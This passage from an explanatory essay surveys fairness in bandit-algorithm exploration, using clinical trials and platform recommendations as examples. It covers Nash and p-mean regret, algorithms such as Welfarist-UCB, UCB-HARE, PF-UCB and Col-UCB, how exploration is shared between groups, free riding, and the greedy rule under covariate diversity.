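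Publishing the rule does not ensure that people know it. In the Massachusetts food-benefit pilot, households received several notices, but 4–6 months after joining, only 62% said they had heard of it. A patient who doesn't know the hospital's rule will assume that "we recommend this treatment" means it is the best one for them. The recommendation then creates a false belief that benefits the hospital. This matters more for a doctor, whose patients rely on that assumption, than for a restaurant app.

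*Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) proposes showing people earlier users' real results instead of recommendations. The platform decides before anyone arrives whose results each person will see, so it can't select the ones that favour a particular option. In the simplest version, it divides early users into separate groups, and each person sees only the results from their own group. In some groups the better option gives poor results by chance, so members try the other one. Later users see the results from all the groups.

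For a fixed number of options, a more elaborate version learns about as fast as the best ordinary bandit algorithms. Early users still choose with less information than the platform has, and some choose a worse option because their group was unlucky. But they can take the results they see at face value, and nobody advises them to choose an option the platform believes is worse.

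## Sharing the cost between early and late arrivals

A platform's first users or a hospital's first patients have less evidence to go on than the people who come later, even if they are treated honestly. One response is to change the algorithm's goal so that a large loss to a few early people counts as worse than the same total loss spread over everyone.

### How a good average can hide a bad start

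Suppose a hospital gives its first 100 patients a treatment that never works, and the next 9,900 a treatment that works for 90% of people. The overall success rate is 89.1%, less than one percentage point below the best possible, even though the first 100 patients had no chance of success. *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barman, Khan and colleagues, 2022) criticizes average regret for hiding this kind of unfairness. Another common measure, simple regret, counts only the expected result for the last patient, so it leaves out all the earlier patients.

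Welfare economists have a family of formulas, called *p*-means, that can give more weight to people with poor prospects. Let *m_t* be person *t*'s expected reward, given the arms' true success rates but before anyone knows which arm the algorithm will pick. If the algorithm tosses a coin between a treatment that works for 90% of people and one that works for 10%, *m_t* is 50%. The *p*-mean of everyone's expected rewards is

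$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When *p* is 1, the score is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the *T*-th root of the product of all *T* values, which economists call Nash social welfare. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the score approaches the lowest value. For any *p* below 1, the score rises if some expected reward moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one without changing the total or reversing their positions.

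A group of 100 people could follow one of two plans. In plan A, the first 10 have a 0.1 chance of success and the other 90 have a 0.9 chance. In plan B, the first 30 have a 0.5 chance and the other 70 have a 0.9 chance.

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Average (*p* = 1) | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Nash social welfare (*p* near 0) | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| *p* = −1 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Worst-off person (*p* towards minus infinity) | 0.10 | 0.50 |

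Plan B raises ten people's chances from 10% to 50% and lowers another twenty people's from 90% to 50%, so it produces four fewer successes on average. But Nash social welfare depends on proportional changes, so raising one person's chance from 10% to 20% counts as much as raising another's from 45% to 90%. When *p* is −1, the first increase counts 4.5 times as much as the second.

The two plans tie when *p* is about 0.3, and mathematics can't determine which *p* is right. Someone who did not know their place in the queue and cared only about their own chance of success would choose plan A.

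The choice of *p* matters less when early patients give up little. In the running example, exploring gives 100 patients a 48% chance of recovery and the other 9,900 a 53.8% chance, compared with 50% for everyone if the hospital never explores. (These figures average over the doctors' uncertainty about the new treatment, whereas *m_t* is normally defined for fixed true rates.) Exploring scores higher for every *p* above about −113, so a hospital would reject it only if it cared about almost nothing but its worst-off patients.

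### Nash regret

Barman and colleagues define Nash regret as the gap between the best arm's mean reward and the geometric mean of what people can expect:

$$\mathrm{NR}_T = \mu^* - \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} m_t\right)^{1/T}$$

If the best treatment works for 90% of people, plan A has a Nash regret of 0.18 and plan B has 0.15. These figures are per person, unlike the totals in earlier sections. Since a geometric mean is never larger than the average, Nash regret is never smaller than average regret.

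An ordinary UCB rule can do very badly by this measure. In Barman and colleagues' example, one treatment always works and the other has a success rate extremely close to zero. UCB has to try the second treatment a few times to find this out. It is almost certain to give that treatment to particular patients, whose expected rewards are therefore close to zero. A few such values are enough to pull the geometric mean down to almost zero.

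Their solution, the Nash Confidence Bound algorithm, begins by assigning patients completely at random. With *k* treatments, each early patient then has at least a 1/*k* chance of getting the best one. After this phase, the algorithm picks the arm with the highest score, as UCB does, but with a bonus that shrinks when an arm's results are poor:

$$\bar{\mu}(a) + 4\sqrt{\frac{\bar{\mu}(a)\,\ln T}{n(a)}}$$

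A refined version has a Nash regret of order √(*k* ln *T* / *T*), nearly the best possible rate even for average regret. Sawarni, Pal and Barman (2023), in *Nash Regret Guarantees for Linear Bandits*, extended the approach to problems where rewards depend linearly on each option's features. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) addresses their open question about the best achievable rate in that setting.

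*p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits* (Krishna, John and colleagues, 2024) extended the measure to other values of *p*. It used random assignment followed by ordinary UCB, but assumed that every arm's expected reward is at least some minimum. With two treatments and outcomes scored 0 or 1, that minimum is above 1, which no treatment can reach, unless there are more than a billion patients.

*Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Ray Chowdhury, 2025) showed that the assumption is unnecessary. Its algorithm, Welfarist-UCB, also assigns patients at random and then switches to ordinary UCB, but it uses the results to decide when to switch. The random phase ends once one treatment has performed well enough, over enough patients, to be clearly better than nothing. This achieves near-optimal Nash regret without a special formula for the bonus.

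For a million patients and Barman and colleagues' two treatments, the three rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Patients who get the useless treatment | Average success rate | Nash social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UCB | 28 | over 99.99% | almost 0 |
| Nash Confidence Bound, first version | about 50,500 | 95% | 93% |
| Welfarist-UCB | about 960 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Ordinary UCB gives the useless treatment to far fewer people than either alternative but gets by far the worst Nash score. The example is extreme because the bad treatment never works. If it worked for even 1% of patients, ordinary UCB's Nash score would also be above 99.9%.

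### The price of protecting the worst-off

When *p* is negative, people with very poor prospects dominate the score. With *q* = −*p*, a larger *q* means stronger protection for the worst-off. The upper bound on Welfarist-UCB's regret grows with the number of treatments, *k*, as *k*^((*q*+1)/2), and nobody knew how much of that growth was avoidable.

Sarkar, Dutta and Ray Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, answered this in July 2026. They proved that, for any algorithm and at least eight treatments, the worst-case regret is at least proportional to

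$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k^{\max(1,\,q)}}{T}}$$

where *σ* measures how much individual results vary.

The proof uses a case with *k* treatments, of which one has some benefit and the rest have none. Before any results come in, an algorithm has on average a 1/*k* chance of picking the good one. The expected amount it learns from each patient is at most proportional to that patient's chance of getting the good treatment, so learning is slowest at the start. These early patients also weigh most heavily in the score. With ten treatments and *q* = 2, a patient with a one-in-ten chance of getting the good treatment adds 100 times as much to the sum inside the *p*-mean as a patient who is certain to get it.

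Suppose the number of treatments rises from 10 to 100, and the hospital wants to keep the same bound on regret. For average regret, it needs 10 times as many patients. With *q* = 2, the new lower bound implies that it needs 100 times as many with any algorithm. Welfarist-UCB's guarantee would require 1,000 times as many. When *q* is 1 or less, protecting the worst-off need not change how regret grows with the number of treatments, apart from logarithmic factors.

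In the limit where only the worst-off person counts, learning can't solve the problem, because somebody has to go first.

### Pairing a risky treatment with a safer one

Sarkar and colleagues also give an algorithm, UCB-HARE (Harmonic Anchored Rank Exploration), that nearly reaches their lower bound. It puts the treatments in a random order and tries the ones near the top more often. With five treatments, the schedule begins 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 4, 1, 5. In the long run, the second treatment in the order gets half as many scheduled trials as the first, and the third gets a third as many. Because the algorithm concentrates on a few treatments, it has a good chance of finding a reasonable one well before it has tested them all.

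Patients arrive in pairs, and a fair coin decides which of the two gets the next treatment on the schedule and which gets the "anchor". The anchor is the treatment with the highest lower confidence limit, provided that this limit is above zero. If the anchor works for 60% of people and the scheduled treatment for 10%, each patient has a 35% chance of success before the toss. Until the algorithm finds an anchor, both patients get the scheduled treatment. Once every treatment has enough results, the algorithm stops pairing patients and follows ordinary UCB.

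In one simulation, Sarkar and colleagues used 200 arms, 195 with a mean reward of 10 and five with means from 200 to 1,000. Under Welfarist-UCB, each person's expected reward stayed at about 25 throughout the random phase, while under UCB-HARE it rose in steps as the algorithm found better anchors. This was a single run, but in another test with 50 arms and a million rounds, averaged over 50 runs, UCB-HARE had lower regret than the other algorithms tested.

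The pairing helps the first arrivals least, because the algorithm has not yet found anything safe to give them. With ten treatments, the proof guarantees the earliest patients only one fortieth of the best treatment's expected reward. If there are a million patients and the best treatment works for 90% of them, the guaranteed minimum does not rise above one fortieth until about 119,000 patients have arrived. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but this guarantee is of little use to a trial with a few hundred participants.

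"Safe" also has a weak meaning here. An anchor only has to be better than zero, so a treatment qualifies if it very probably works for more than 0% of patients. A hospital with an established treatment could set a much higher standard by using that treatment as the anchor from the start.

### What counts as zero

These measures require every treatment's mean reward to be zero or more, because a geometric mean makes no sense with negative numbers. Sarkar, Pandey and Ray Chowdhury defend the assumption by saying that researchers normally screen out treatments that are harmful on average before a trial begins.

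Screening does not settle where to set zero on the scoring scale, and that choice can change which plan counts as fairer. The comparison of plans A and B scored a failure as 0 and a success as 1, which is reasonable if failure means death. If failure means living with a disease that makes life half as good, scores of 1 and 2 are more natural. Plan A's early patients then expect 1.1 instead of 0.1, and its later patients expect 1.9. The geometric mean is now 1.80 for plan A and 1.77 for plan B, so plan A counts as fairer. Adding 1 to every score never changes which plan has the better average, but it can change which has the higher geometric mean. A hospital that wants to use Nash regret therefore has to decide how bad failure is before it can say who is badly off.

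### Equal lotteries and unequal outcomes

The *p*-mean is calculated from each person's prospects before the algorithm makes its choice. Suppose a hospital will give one of two patients a treatment that works for 90% of people and the other a treatment that works for 10%. If the hospital has already decided who gets which, the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. If it tosses a coin, each patient has a 50% chance of success and the geometric mean is 0.5, even though one patient still gets the worse treatment.

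This is why random assignment did so well in the table of three rules. The first version of the Nash Confidence Bound algorithm gives the useless treatment to about 50,500 people, but each of them had an even chance of avoiding it. Ordinary UCB gives it to 28 people who had almost no chance of avoiding it. An even chance has some value because the hospital has not singled anyone out, but not enough to justify giving tens of thousands more people a useless treatment. The hospital could instead pair each of the 28 with another patient and toss a coin. About 28 people would still get the useless treatment, and the Nash score would rise from almost 0 to over 99.99%.

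Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, objects that a clinical trial happens only once, so what matters is the treatments patients actually receive, not an average over all the ways the trial might have gone. Ghosh's alternative takes the geometric mean within each possible run and only then averages over runs:

$$\mu^* - E\left[\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)\right)^{1/T}\right]$$

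For the two patients above, the geometric mean is 0.3 with or without the coin. Ghosh's measure is stricter than Nash regret, but Ghosh gives an algorithm whose regret shrinks at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Another result bounds the regret of a single run with high probability, which is closer to what a hospital running one trial would want to know.

The stricter measure needs a stronger assumption, that every arm's mean is above some positive minimum. If even one patient gets a treatment with no chance of working, the product for that run is zero. Barman and colleagues considered the same formula but preferred their own because it assesses each person's prospects. They also rejected a version based on actual outcomes, since a single failure would make the score zero even if every patient had received the best treatment. Ghosh's version is a sensible compromise, because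 it depends on which treatment each patient received but not on whether the treatment worked.

### The advantage of arriving late

Some patients can improve their chance of recovery by waiting to enroll. In the earlier trial of 20 patients, Thompson sampling gave the next patient an 80% chance of getting the leading treatment and, on the evidence so far, a 55% chance of recovery. A patient who enrolled at the start had an equal chance of getting either treatment and a 50% chance of recovery. Waiting therefore raises the chance of recovery by five percentage points, as long as the disease does not get worse in the meantime.

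Not everyone can wait, because later patients have better odds only if others enrol first. Sim adds that the sickest patients often can't wait, and that only people who understand how the odds will change can time their enrolment well. The burden of going first would then fall on people who are already worse off. Waiting could also bias the results of an adaptive trial, because recovery rates would trend upward if healthier patients enrolled later.

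How often patients would wait is unclear. Legocki, Meurer and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical trialist perspectives on the ethics of adaptive clinical trials*, surveyed 53 people involved in planning trials, including doctors, statisticians, regulators and patient advocates. Fairness between early and late patients rarely came up. Many of those surveyed worked on emergencies such as strokes, where patients can't wait for better odds. Legocki and colleagues also think cancer patients are unlikely to delay treatment for this reason. The incentive to wait is probably strongest for stable, long-term conditions, where a few months' delay does little harm.

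Even if nobody waits on purpose, Saxman considers it unjust that otherwise equal patients have different chances because they enrolled on different dates. One reply is that the trial applies the same rule to everyone, giving each patient the odds that the current evidence supports. Sim doubts that a fair procedure is enough when its results are so uneven. Christopher Palmer replies that treating tomorrow's patients better than today's is what medical progress means. Sim answers that nobody decides when people fall ill, whereas researchers choose the design that gives late participants better odds.

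That answer does not show that fixed odds would be fairer. Researchers who choose to run a conventional trial also know that people who fall ill after it ends will benefit more than its participants. Keeping the odds at 50:50 would make early and late participants equal only by taking the better odds away from the late ones. Legocki and colleagues point out that the earliest participants are no worse off than they would be in a trial that never adapts. If the two trials are the same size and adapting lowers nobody's chances, the adaptive trial scores at least as well on every *p*-mean, including the one that counts only the worst-off person.

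## Sharing the cost between groups

A hospital can treat early and late patients alike and still do nearly all of its exploration on one group of patients. Baek and Farias (2021) prove in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* that minimising total regret can require this, because some groups lose less than others by trying an inferior treatment.

### Why one group does all the exploring

Their simplest example has two equally large groups of patients and three treatments. Group A can take treatment 1 or 2, and group B can take treatment 1 or 3, perhaps because of other drugs the patients are on. On a health scale, treatment 1 averages 0, treatment 2 averages 0.5 and treatment 3 averages 0.7, and individual results have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose doctors know only the averages for treatments 2 and 3, so they have to try treatment 1 to learn that it is worse for both groups. Each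 patient who gets it does worse on average, by 0.5 points in group A or 0.7 points in group B.

The Lai–Robbins bound implies that, for results like these, a consistently good learner must try treatment 1 about 2 ln *T* / *d*² times, where *d* is the gap between treatment 1 and the group's best treatment. With 22,000 patients, ln *T* is almost exactly 10, so group A needs 80 trials and group B needs 41. Group B needs fewer because its gap is larger and so easier to detect. As before, the formula is only approximate for a limited number of patients.

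If the groups share their results, 80 trials are enough for both. Group A would lose 40 points by doing all of them, and group B would lose 56. An algorithm that minimises total regret therefore tries treatment 1 almost entirely on group A.

The total doesn't reveal this, so researchers also calculate group regret, the part of total regret that falls on members of one group:

$$R_g(T) = E\left[\sum_{t:\,g_t = g} \bigl(\mu^*_g - \mu(a_t)\bigr)\right]$$

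Here *g_t* is the group that person *t* belongs to, and *μ\*_g* is the mean reward of the best arm available to group *g*. In the example, group A has a regret of 40 and group B has none.

A refined UCB rule called KL-UCB produces this split without any instruction to treat the groups differently. Its score for treatment 1 rises slowly over time and drops whenever a patient tries the treatment. Patients in group A get treatment 1 once the score passes 0.5, while patients in group B get it only if the score passes 0.7. The score rarely gets that high, because a patient in group A usually tries the treatment first and the score drops again. In a simulation of 3,000 patients, averaged over 500 runs, group B's regret stopped growing after about 200 patients.

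Baek and Farias prove a general version of this result. If one group's best treatment is worse than every other group's, any algorithm that minimises total regret leaves that group no better off in the long run than if it had learned alone. They call this outcome perverse because the most disadvantaged group gains nothing from sharing its results. "Disadvantaged" here means only that the group's best treatment is worse than the other groups'. The group need not be poor or face discrimination.

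Groups conflict only over treatments that are inferior for everyone who can take them. If treatment 1 averaged 0.6, it would be group A's best option, so group A's patients would take it anyway, and group B would learn about it without anyone taking an inferior treatment.

### Bargaining from what each group could do alone

Baek and Farias decide what split would be fair by treating the groups as parties to a bargain. Each group could refuse to share and learn only from its own patients, in which case group A's regret would be 40 and group B's about 29. A group's gain from sharing is how far its regret falls below that figure. When group A does all the exploring, it gains nothing and group B gains about 29.

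In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed four conditions for a fair bargain:

1. No other agreement would make one party better off without making another worse off.
2. If the parties are in identical positions, they gain equally.
3. Measuring one party's gains in different units does not change the agreement.
4. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen does not change it either.

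Nash proved that only one rule meets all four, which is to choose the agreement with the largest product of gains. For groups sharing exploration, that means maximising

$$\prod_g \bigl(R_g^{\text{alone}} - R_g\bigr)$$

Nash social welfare, one of the *p*-means, also multiplies people's rewards together, but it doesn't specify what counts as zero reward. Here, zero gain means that a group would do equally well alone.

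If group B does a share *q* of the 80 trials, group A gains 40*q* and group B gains about 29 − 56*q*. The product of the two gains is largest when *q* is about a quarter, so group B does 20 trials and group A does 60. The table compares this split with other ways of dividing the trials, with figures rounded to whole points.

| How the groups explore | Group A's regret | Group B's regret | Total |
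|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 40 | 29 | 69 |
| Lowest total regret | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 30 | 14 | 44 |
| Equal regret | 23 | 23 | 47 |

Baek and Farias also give an algorithm, PF-UCB, that reaches the Nash solution in the long run. It keeps estimating what share of the trials each group should do. When a patient arrives, it finds the treatments that have the highest UCB score for at least one group. If the patient can take one of these and their group has done less than its share of the trials, they get that treatment. Otherwise they get the treatment that looks best.

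In the simulation, total regret after 3,000 patients was 4.7% higher under PF-UCB than under KL-UCB. The price of fairness, the share of the total gain from cooperation that the groups give up, was 6.5%. Both figures should rise with more patients, since the formulas behind the table imply limits of 10% and 14%.

The price of fairness depends heavily on which groups can take which treatments. When Baek and Farias generated problems with 50 groups and randomly chose the treatments each group could take, the median price was 1.5%. In another set of problems, each small group had a poor treatment that it shared only with one large group, which could take every treatment. The large group could learn from all the others' exploration, so sharing the work fairly meant moving many trials of those poor treatments onto it. The median price was then 33% with three groups and 52% with 50.

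### The warfarin study

The right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, can differ tenfold between patients, and a wrong dose can do serious harm. Baek and Farias used records of 5,700 patients for whom doctors had already found the right dose by trial and error. They sorted doses into low, medium and high, and gave the algorithm a reward of 1 for choosing the right category. They then fitted a model to the records and calculated the long-run regret for each of three racial groups, labelled A, B and C, as a multiple of ln *T*.

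| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret if each group learns alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
| Regret when the total is lowest | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
| Regret under the Nash solution | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 |
| Gain when the total is lowest | 23.7 | 69.2 | 7.6 | 100.4 |
| Gain under the Nash solution | 25.6 | 49.4 | 24.6 | 99.6 |

When the algorithm minimises total regret, group C bears 90% of it and gains little from the other groups' data. The Nash solution raises group C's gain from 7.6 to 24.6 and lowers the total gain by only 0.8%. Group B is the only group whose gain falls. Group C still bears about two thirds of the regret, and group A bears none.

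The effect was smaller when Baek and Farias divided the patients by age instead. The gain for patients under 70 rose from 13.1 to 15.4, and the total gain fell by about 6%.

The study involved no experiment on patients, and its calculation assumes that the fitted model is correct. The reward is also the same for every wrong dose category, although giving a high dose to someone who needs a low one is more dangerous than giving them a medium one. Still, the study shows that a large change in who explores can reduce the total reward very little.

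*Exact Regret Frontiers and Externality Scheduling in Centralized Serial-Dictatorship Bandits* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A platform assigns three workers to three shifts, giving priority to senior workers, while it learns how well each shift suits each worker. Everyone must have a shift, so trying one worker on a new shift displaces another. Most of the learning consists of trying the senior worker on the second shift and the middle worker on the third, 200 ln *T* times each.

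The platform can run both tests at once, which leaves the junior worker on the worst shift every time, or run them one after the other, in which case the middle worker takes that shift during the senior worker's test.

| | Senior worker's regret | Middle worker's regret | Junior worker's regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests at once | 22 | 20 | 202 | 244 |
| One test after the other | 22 | 222 | 2 | 246 |

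The platform learns the same things either way, and the total regret differs by less than 1%. But minimising the total would give the most junior worker a hundred times as much regret as necessary.

### Free riding

In Baek and Farias's example, an algorithm decides that group B will not explore. When people or organisations make their own decisions, some may choose to let others do the exploring. In *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, Jung, Kannan and Lutz show that a free rider who can see a competent learner's choices and results can keep their regret below a fixed limit, however long the process lasts. Someone who learns alone must accept regret that grows with ln *T*.

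The free rider checks, at intervals that double in length, whether the other person has tried every option often enough. If so, the free rider picks the option with the best results and stays with it until the next check. If not, the free rider makes up the missing trials. This is rarely necessary, because a competent learner keeps testing the alternatives.

The free rider may not need to see the other person's results. If that person follows a standard UCB rule, the free rider only needs to copy the option that person has chosen most often. Jung and colleagues point out that advertisers can already pay for services that track where competitors place their ads.

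Copying is less reliable when people want different things. Suppose you like quiet restaurants and see another diner enjoying a restaurant you haven't tried. It may be quiet, or the diner may like noise. Jung and colleagues prove that when preferences differ, a free rider may need to know both the others' preferences and their results. If either is missing, the free rider's regret can still grow with ln *T*.

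If everyone hopes to free ride, too little exploration takes place. Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, propose sharing results only with those who do their share of the exploration. If ten hospitals were testing the same treatments, for example, each would work out in every round whether it expected to do better by staying in the group or by leaving. Those that stayed would give the treatments that a joint plan assigned them and prove to one another that they had done so. They would exchange results only after that, because a hospital that saw the others' results first could skip its own exploration and leave with what it had learned.

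Barnea and colleagues prove that no hospital can expect to gain by breaking these rules while the others follow them. With ten hospitals, each one's regret can be roughly a tenth of what it would be alone. But the scheme requires results that nobody can fake. Its only penalty is to withhold medical knowledge, so if a hospital's managers refuse to explore, its patients get worse care because of a decision the patients did not make.

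### When a majority makes a minority worse off

Raghavan and colleagues give an example in which, unlike in the cases so far, sharing data leaves a group worse off than learning alone. They define minority regret as the group regret of a minority, and the group externality as how much the majority's presence changes that regret.

A navigation app sends drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Most of the minority can reach only the bottom bridge, but one minority driver in twenty can reach both. The app has a choice only for these drivers, who are 0.25% of the total.

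Suppose the app uses LinUCB, a version of UCB for problems with contexts. When everyone uses the app, it collects far more data on the top bridge, so the bottom bridge gets a larger uncertainty bonus and the app sends drivers who can use either bridge over the bottom one. If only the minority used the app, most of the data would be about the bottom bridge, and the app would send drivers who have a choice over the top bridge instead.

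The majority's presence raises minority regret from a constant to an amount that grows with √*T* if the top bridge is better, and lowers it by the same amount if the bottom bridge is better. The two groups' interests don't conflict, because one bridge is best for everyone who can choose. When the app picks the right bridge, it does so because its bonus happens to favour that bridge, not because it has learned which one is better.

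Ignoring the majority's data helps in one case and hurts in the other, so it would not solve the problem. Raghavan and colleagues prove that if each bridge is equally likely to be the better one, any algorithm's expected minority regret grows at least in proportion to √*T*. No algorithm can therefore match the better of LinUCB's two results in both cases.

The proof depends on making the bridges very similar. Their expected rewards differ by 1/√*T*, so the longer the app runs, the smaller the difference, and *T* trips are never enough to tell the bridges apart reliably. With a million trips, one bridge might get drivers to work on time 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. The app can choose between the bridges for about 2,500 drivers, and sending them all over the worse bridge would make two or three more of them late.

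Baek and Farias reply that the harm disappears in the long run, and the majority can only help, if the difference between the bridges stays fixed while the number of trips grows. Drivers without a choice then provide plenty of data on both bridges without incurring regret, and the regret of those with a choice grows more slowly than ln *T*. Without the majority, only the drivers with a choice could test the top bridge, and their regret would grow with ln *T* if that bridge was worse.

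Both results are correct, but Baek and Farias's method counts any regret that grows more slowly than ln *T* as zero, including harm to early users that later users' gains do not repay. The harm in Raghavan and colleagues' example is real, though it lasts only while the options are too similar to tell apart, so no single driver loses much. The example is better evidence that more data can make a group worse off than that this often matters in practice. (Raghavan and colleagues also find that the greedy rule nearly removes the effect when people's circumstances vary enough.)

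### Protecting the group with the most regret

Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, avoid the long-run assumption by studying a fixed number of rounds. They also have a different goal, minimizing the largest group regret.

The Col-UCB algorithm keeps a list of arms that might still be best for some group that hasn't yet identified its best arm. In each round, it divides the testing of these arms among the groups so that the least-tested arm gets as many trials as possible, subject to a limit on how much any group can expect to lose in that round. Groups for which an arm is clearly bad therefore test it less. The limit tightens as evidence builds up. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee.

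How much the groups gain from cooperating depends on how many treatments they share. If 100 groups can all take the same treatments, the worst-case regret of each is about a tenth of what it would be alone. If they have no treatments in common, cooperation doesn't reduce their regret. When they share only some treatments, the guarantee improves slowly with the number of groups. Once enough groups share every treatment for cooperation to help, halving the guaranteed limit on the largest regret takes eight times as many groups per treatment.

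In the example with groups A and B, this goal gives each group a regret of 23 points. Both still do better than they would alone, but that isn't guaranteed. Suppose treatment 3 averaged 0.9 instead of 0.7. Group B would then need even fewer trials of treatment 1, and its regret from learning alone would be only 22. Equalising regret would raise it to about 26, so group B would do better alone. This can't happen under the Nash solution, which requires every group to gain.

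Col-UCB can also make a group test an arm that has been ruled out for that group but might still be best for another. Group B has the evidence it needs after 41 trials of treatment 1, so a group B patient who takes the treatment after that explores only for group A's benefit. Nash bargaining also allows this, but only if the group as a whole still benefits.

### Whether equal burdens are the right aim

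When groups differ in how much they need the knowledge, equal regret gives them unequal benefits. In the original example, group A gains 17 points compared with learning alone, while group B gains only 5. If the group that benefits more should bear more of the regret, group A should do more of the exploring. The Nash solution shifts exploration toward group A, with gains of 10 for group A and 14 for group B.

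But group B was better off to begin with, because its best treatment is better. Regret doesn't measure this difference, because it compares each group only with the best that group could have had. Even if group B did all 80 trials, its 11,000 patients would average 0.695 points, compared with 0.5 in group A. Baek and Farias accept that unequal access to treatments may itself be unfair, but they set this inequality aside because it would remain even if doctors knew every treatment's effects.

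However, concern for the worse off does not always favour moving exploration to group B. A patient who takes treatment 1 can expect 0 points whichever group they belong to. If that patient comes from group A, someone in group B keeps an expected 0.7 points, compared with only 0.5 for someone in group A if the patient comes from group B. If we judge by the treatments individual patients receive, it is better for group A to explore, however much extra weight we give to the worst off.

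The argument for sharing exploration needs another basis. One possible reason is that, before anyone knows who will get treatment 1, every patient in group A has worse prospects than every patient in group B, and exploring lowers group A's prospects further. Another is that membership of the group matters in itself, for example because earlier researchers repeatedly used its members as subjects. This second reason is a good one for sharing exploration between racial groups, but a weak one when the groups differ only in which drug they take.

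Group totals can also hide large differences between individuals, because the long-run formulas do not depend on how many people are in each group. Under the Nash solution, group A does 60 trials of treatment 1 and group B does 20. If each group has 11,000 members, a patient has about a 0.5% chance of getting treatment 1 in group A and a 0.2% chance in group B. If group A instead has 1,100 of the 22,000 patients, the chance rises above 5% in group A and falls to 0.1% in group B. A hospital that wants to protect a minority should therefore look at regret per patient as well as group regret.

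Leaving a group out of exploration can harm it. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (Chien, Deliu and colleagues, 2022) notes that under international guidelines, researchers should distribute the burdens and benefits of research equitably and justify leaving any group out. Trials have often left out women and ethnic minorities, who may then get treatments that are ineffective or harmful for them. For example, women have notably more adverse drug reactions than men, yet few trials examine sex differences.

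The way researchers measure accuracy can make this worse. *Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments* (2026) points out that weighting errors by group size demands more accuracy for larger groups. Suppose a hospital allows wrong recommendations in each of two groups to add up to one percentage point to its overall error rate. A group with 90% of the patients can then have an error rate of about 1.1%, while a group with 10% of the patients can have a rate of 10%.

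In Baek and Farias's first example, treatment 1 works equally well in both groups, so each can rely on the other's results. The warfarin calculation similarly assumes that one model fits all three racial groups. Group A appears to do best because it bears no regret and gets the full benefit of the others' exploration. But if its patients respond to the drug differently from the other groups, they will get doses based on those groups' results, and the algorithm will have explored too little among them to find the mistake.

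## Ways to learn with fewer knowingly inferior choices

Patients differ, so a treatment that looks worse for one may look best for another. When this happens, a hospital can give every patient the treatment that looks best for that patient and still collect results on several treatments. If a treatment looks worse for everyone, the hospital can learn about it only by giving it to someone for whom another treatment looks better.

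### When differences between people do the exploring

Suppose patients' scores on a blood test are spread evenly from −1 to 1. For a patient with score *x*, treatment A works with probability 50 + 20*x* percent and treatment B with probability 50 − 20*x* percent, so A is better for patients with positive scores and B for patients with negative scores. The doctors initially believe the reverse, expecting success rates of 50 − 5*x* percent for A and 50 + 5*x* percent for B.

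The greedy rule therefore gives A to the low scorers and B to the high scorers. The doctors expect 52.5% of each group to recover, but only 40% do. Since A did badly among low scorers, and the doctors assume its effect follows a straight line, they conclude that it does well among high scorers. The results for B correct their other mistake in the same way. If the doctors go by the results alone, the first 100 patients are enough to reverse the assignments about 99% of the time, without anyone receiving a treatment that looked worse for them, and from then on 60% of patients recover.

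The method works here because a wrong belief about who should get A still sends A to somebody. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, turned this into a general condition called covariate diversity. Let *X* be the list of a patient's recorded characteristics, and suppose each treatment's expected reward is a weighted sum of them, with different unknown weights for each treatment. The condition is that, for some positive number *λ₀* and every possible list of weights *u*,

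$$\lambda_{\min}\Bigl(E\bigl[XX^{\top}\,\mathbf{1}\{X^{\top}u \ge 0\}\bigr]\Bigr) \ge \lambda_0$$

*u* is the difference between the two treatments' estimated weights, so the indicator **1** picks out the patients who would get the first treatment. The smallest eigenvalue, *λ*_min, measures how much those patients vary along the dimension where they vary least. The condition therefore means that each treatment goes to patients varied enough to reveal all of its weights, however wrong the current estimates are. In the blood-test example *λ₀* is 1/6, so Bastani and colleagues' proof shows that each treatment gets at least a sixth of the patients, though each actually gets half.

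With two treatments, and not too many patients for whom they are nearly tied, the greedy rule's regret then grows only with log *T*, the best rate any algorithm can achieve.

### A new treatment that looks best for nobody

The condition fails if one treatment can have a fixed advantage for everyone, as in the running example. Suppose the standard treatment works for 50% of patients whatever their score, and the doctors expect the new one to work for 48 + *x* percent, which ranges from 47% to 49%. The new treatment looks worse for every patient, so the greedy rule still never tries it.

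Larger differences between patients would help. If the doctors expected 48 + 5*x* percent, the new treatment would look best for everyone with a score above 0.4, which is 30% of patients. Their results would then show whether the doctors had underrated it. But a run of bad luck could still lower the estimate for an average patient from 48% to below 45%. The new treatment would again look best for nobody, and the greedy rule would drop it for good.

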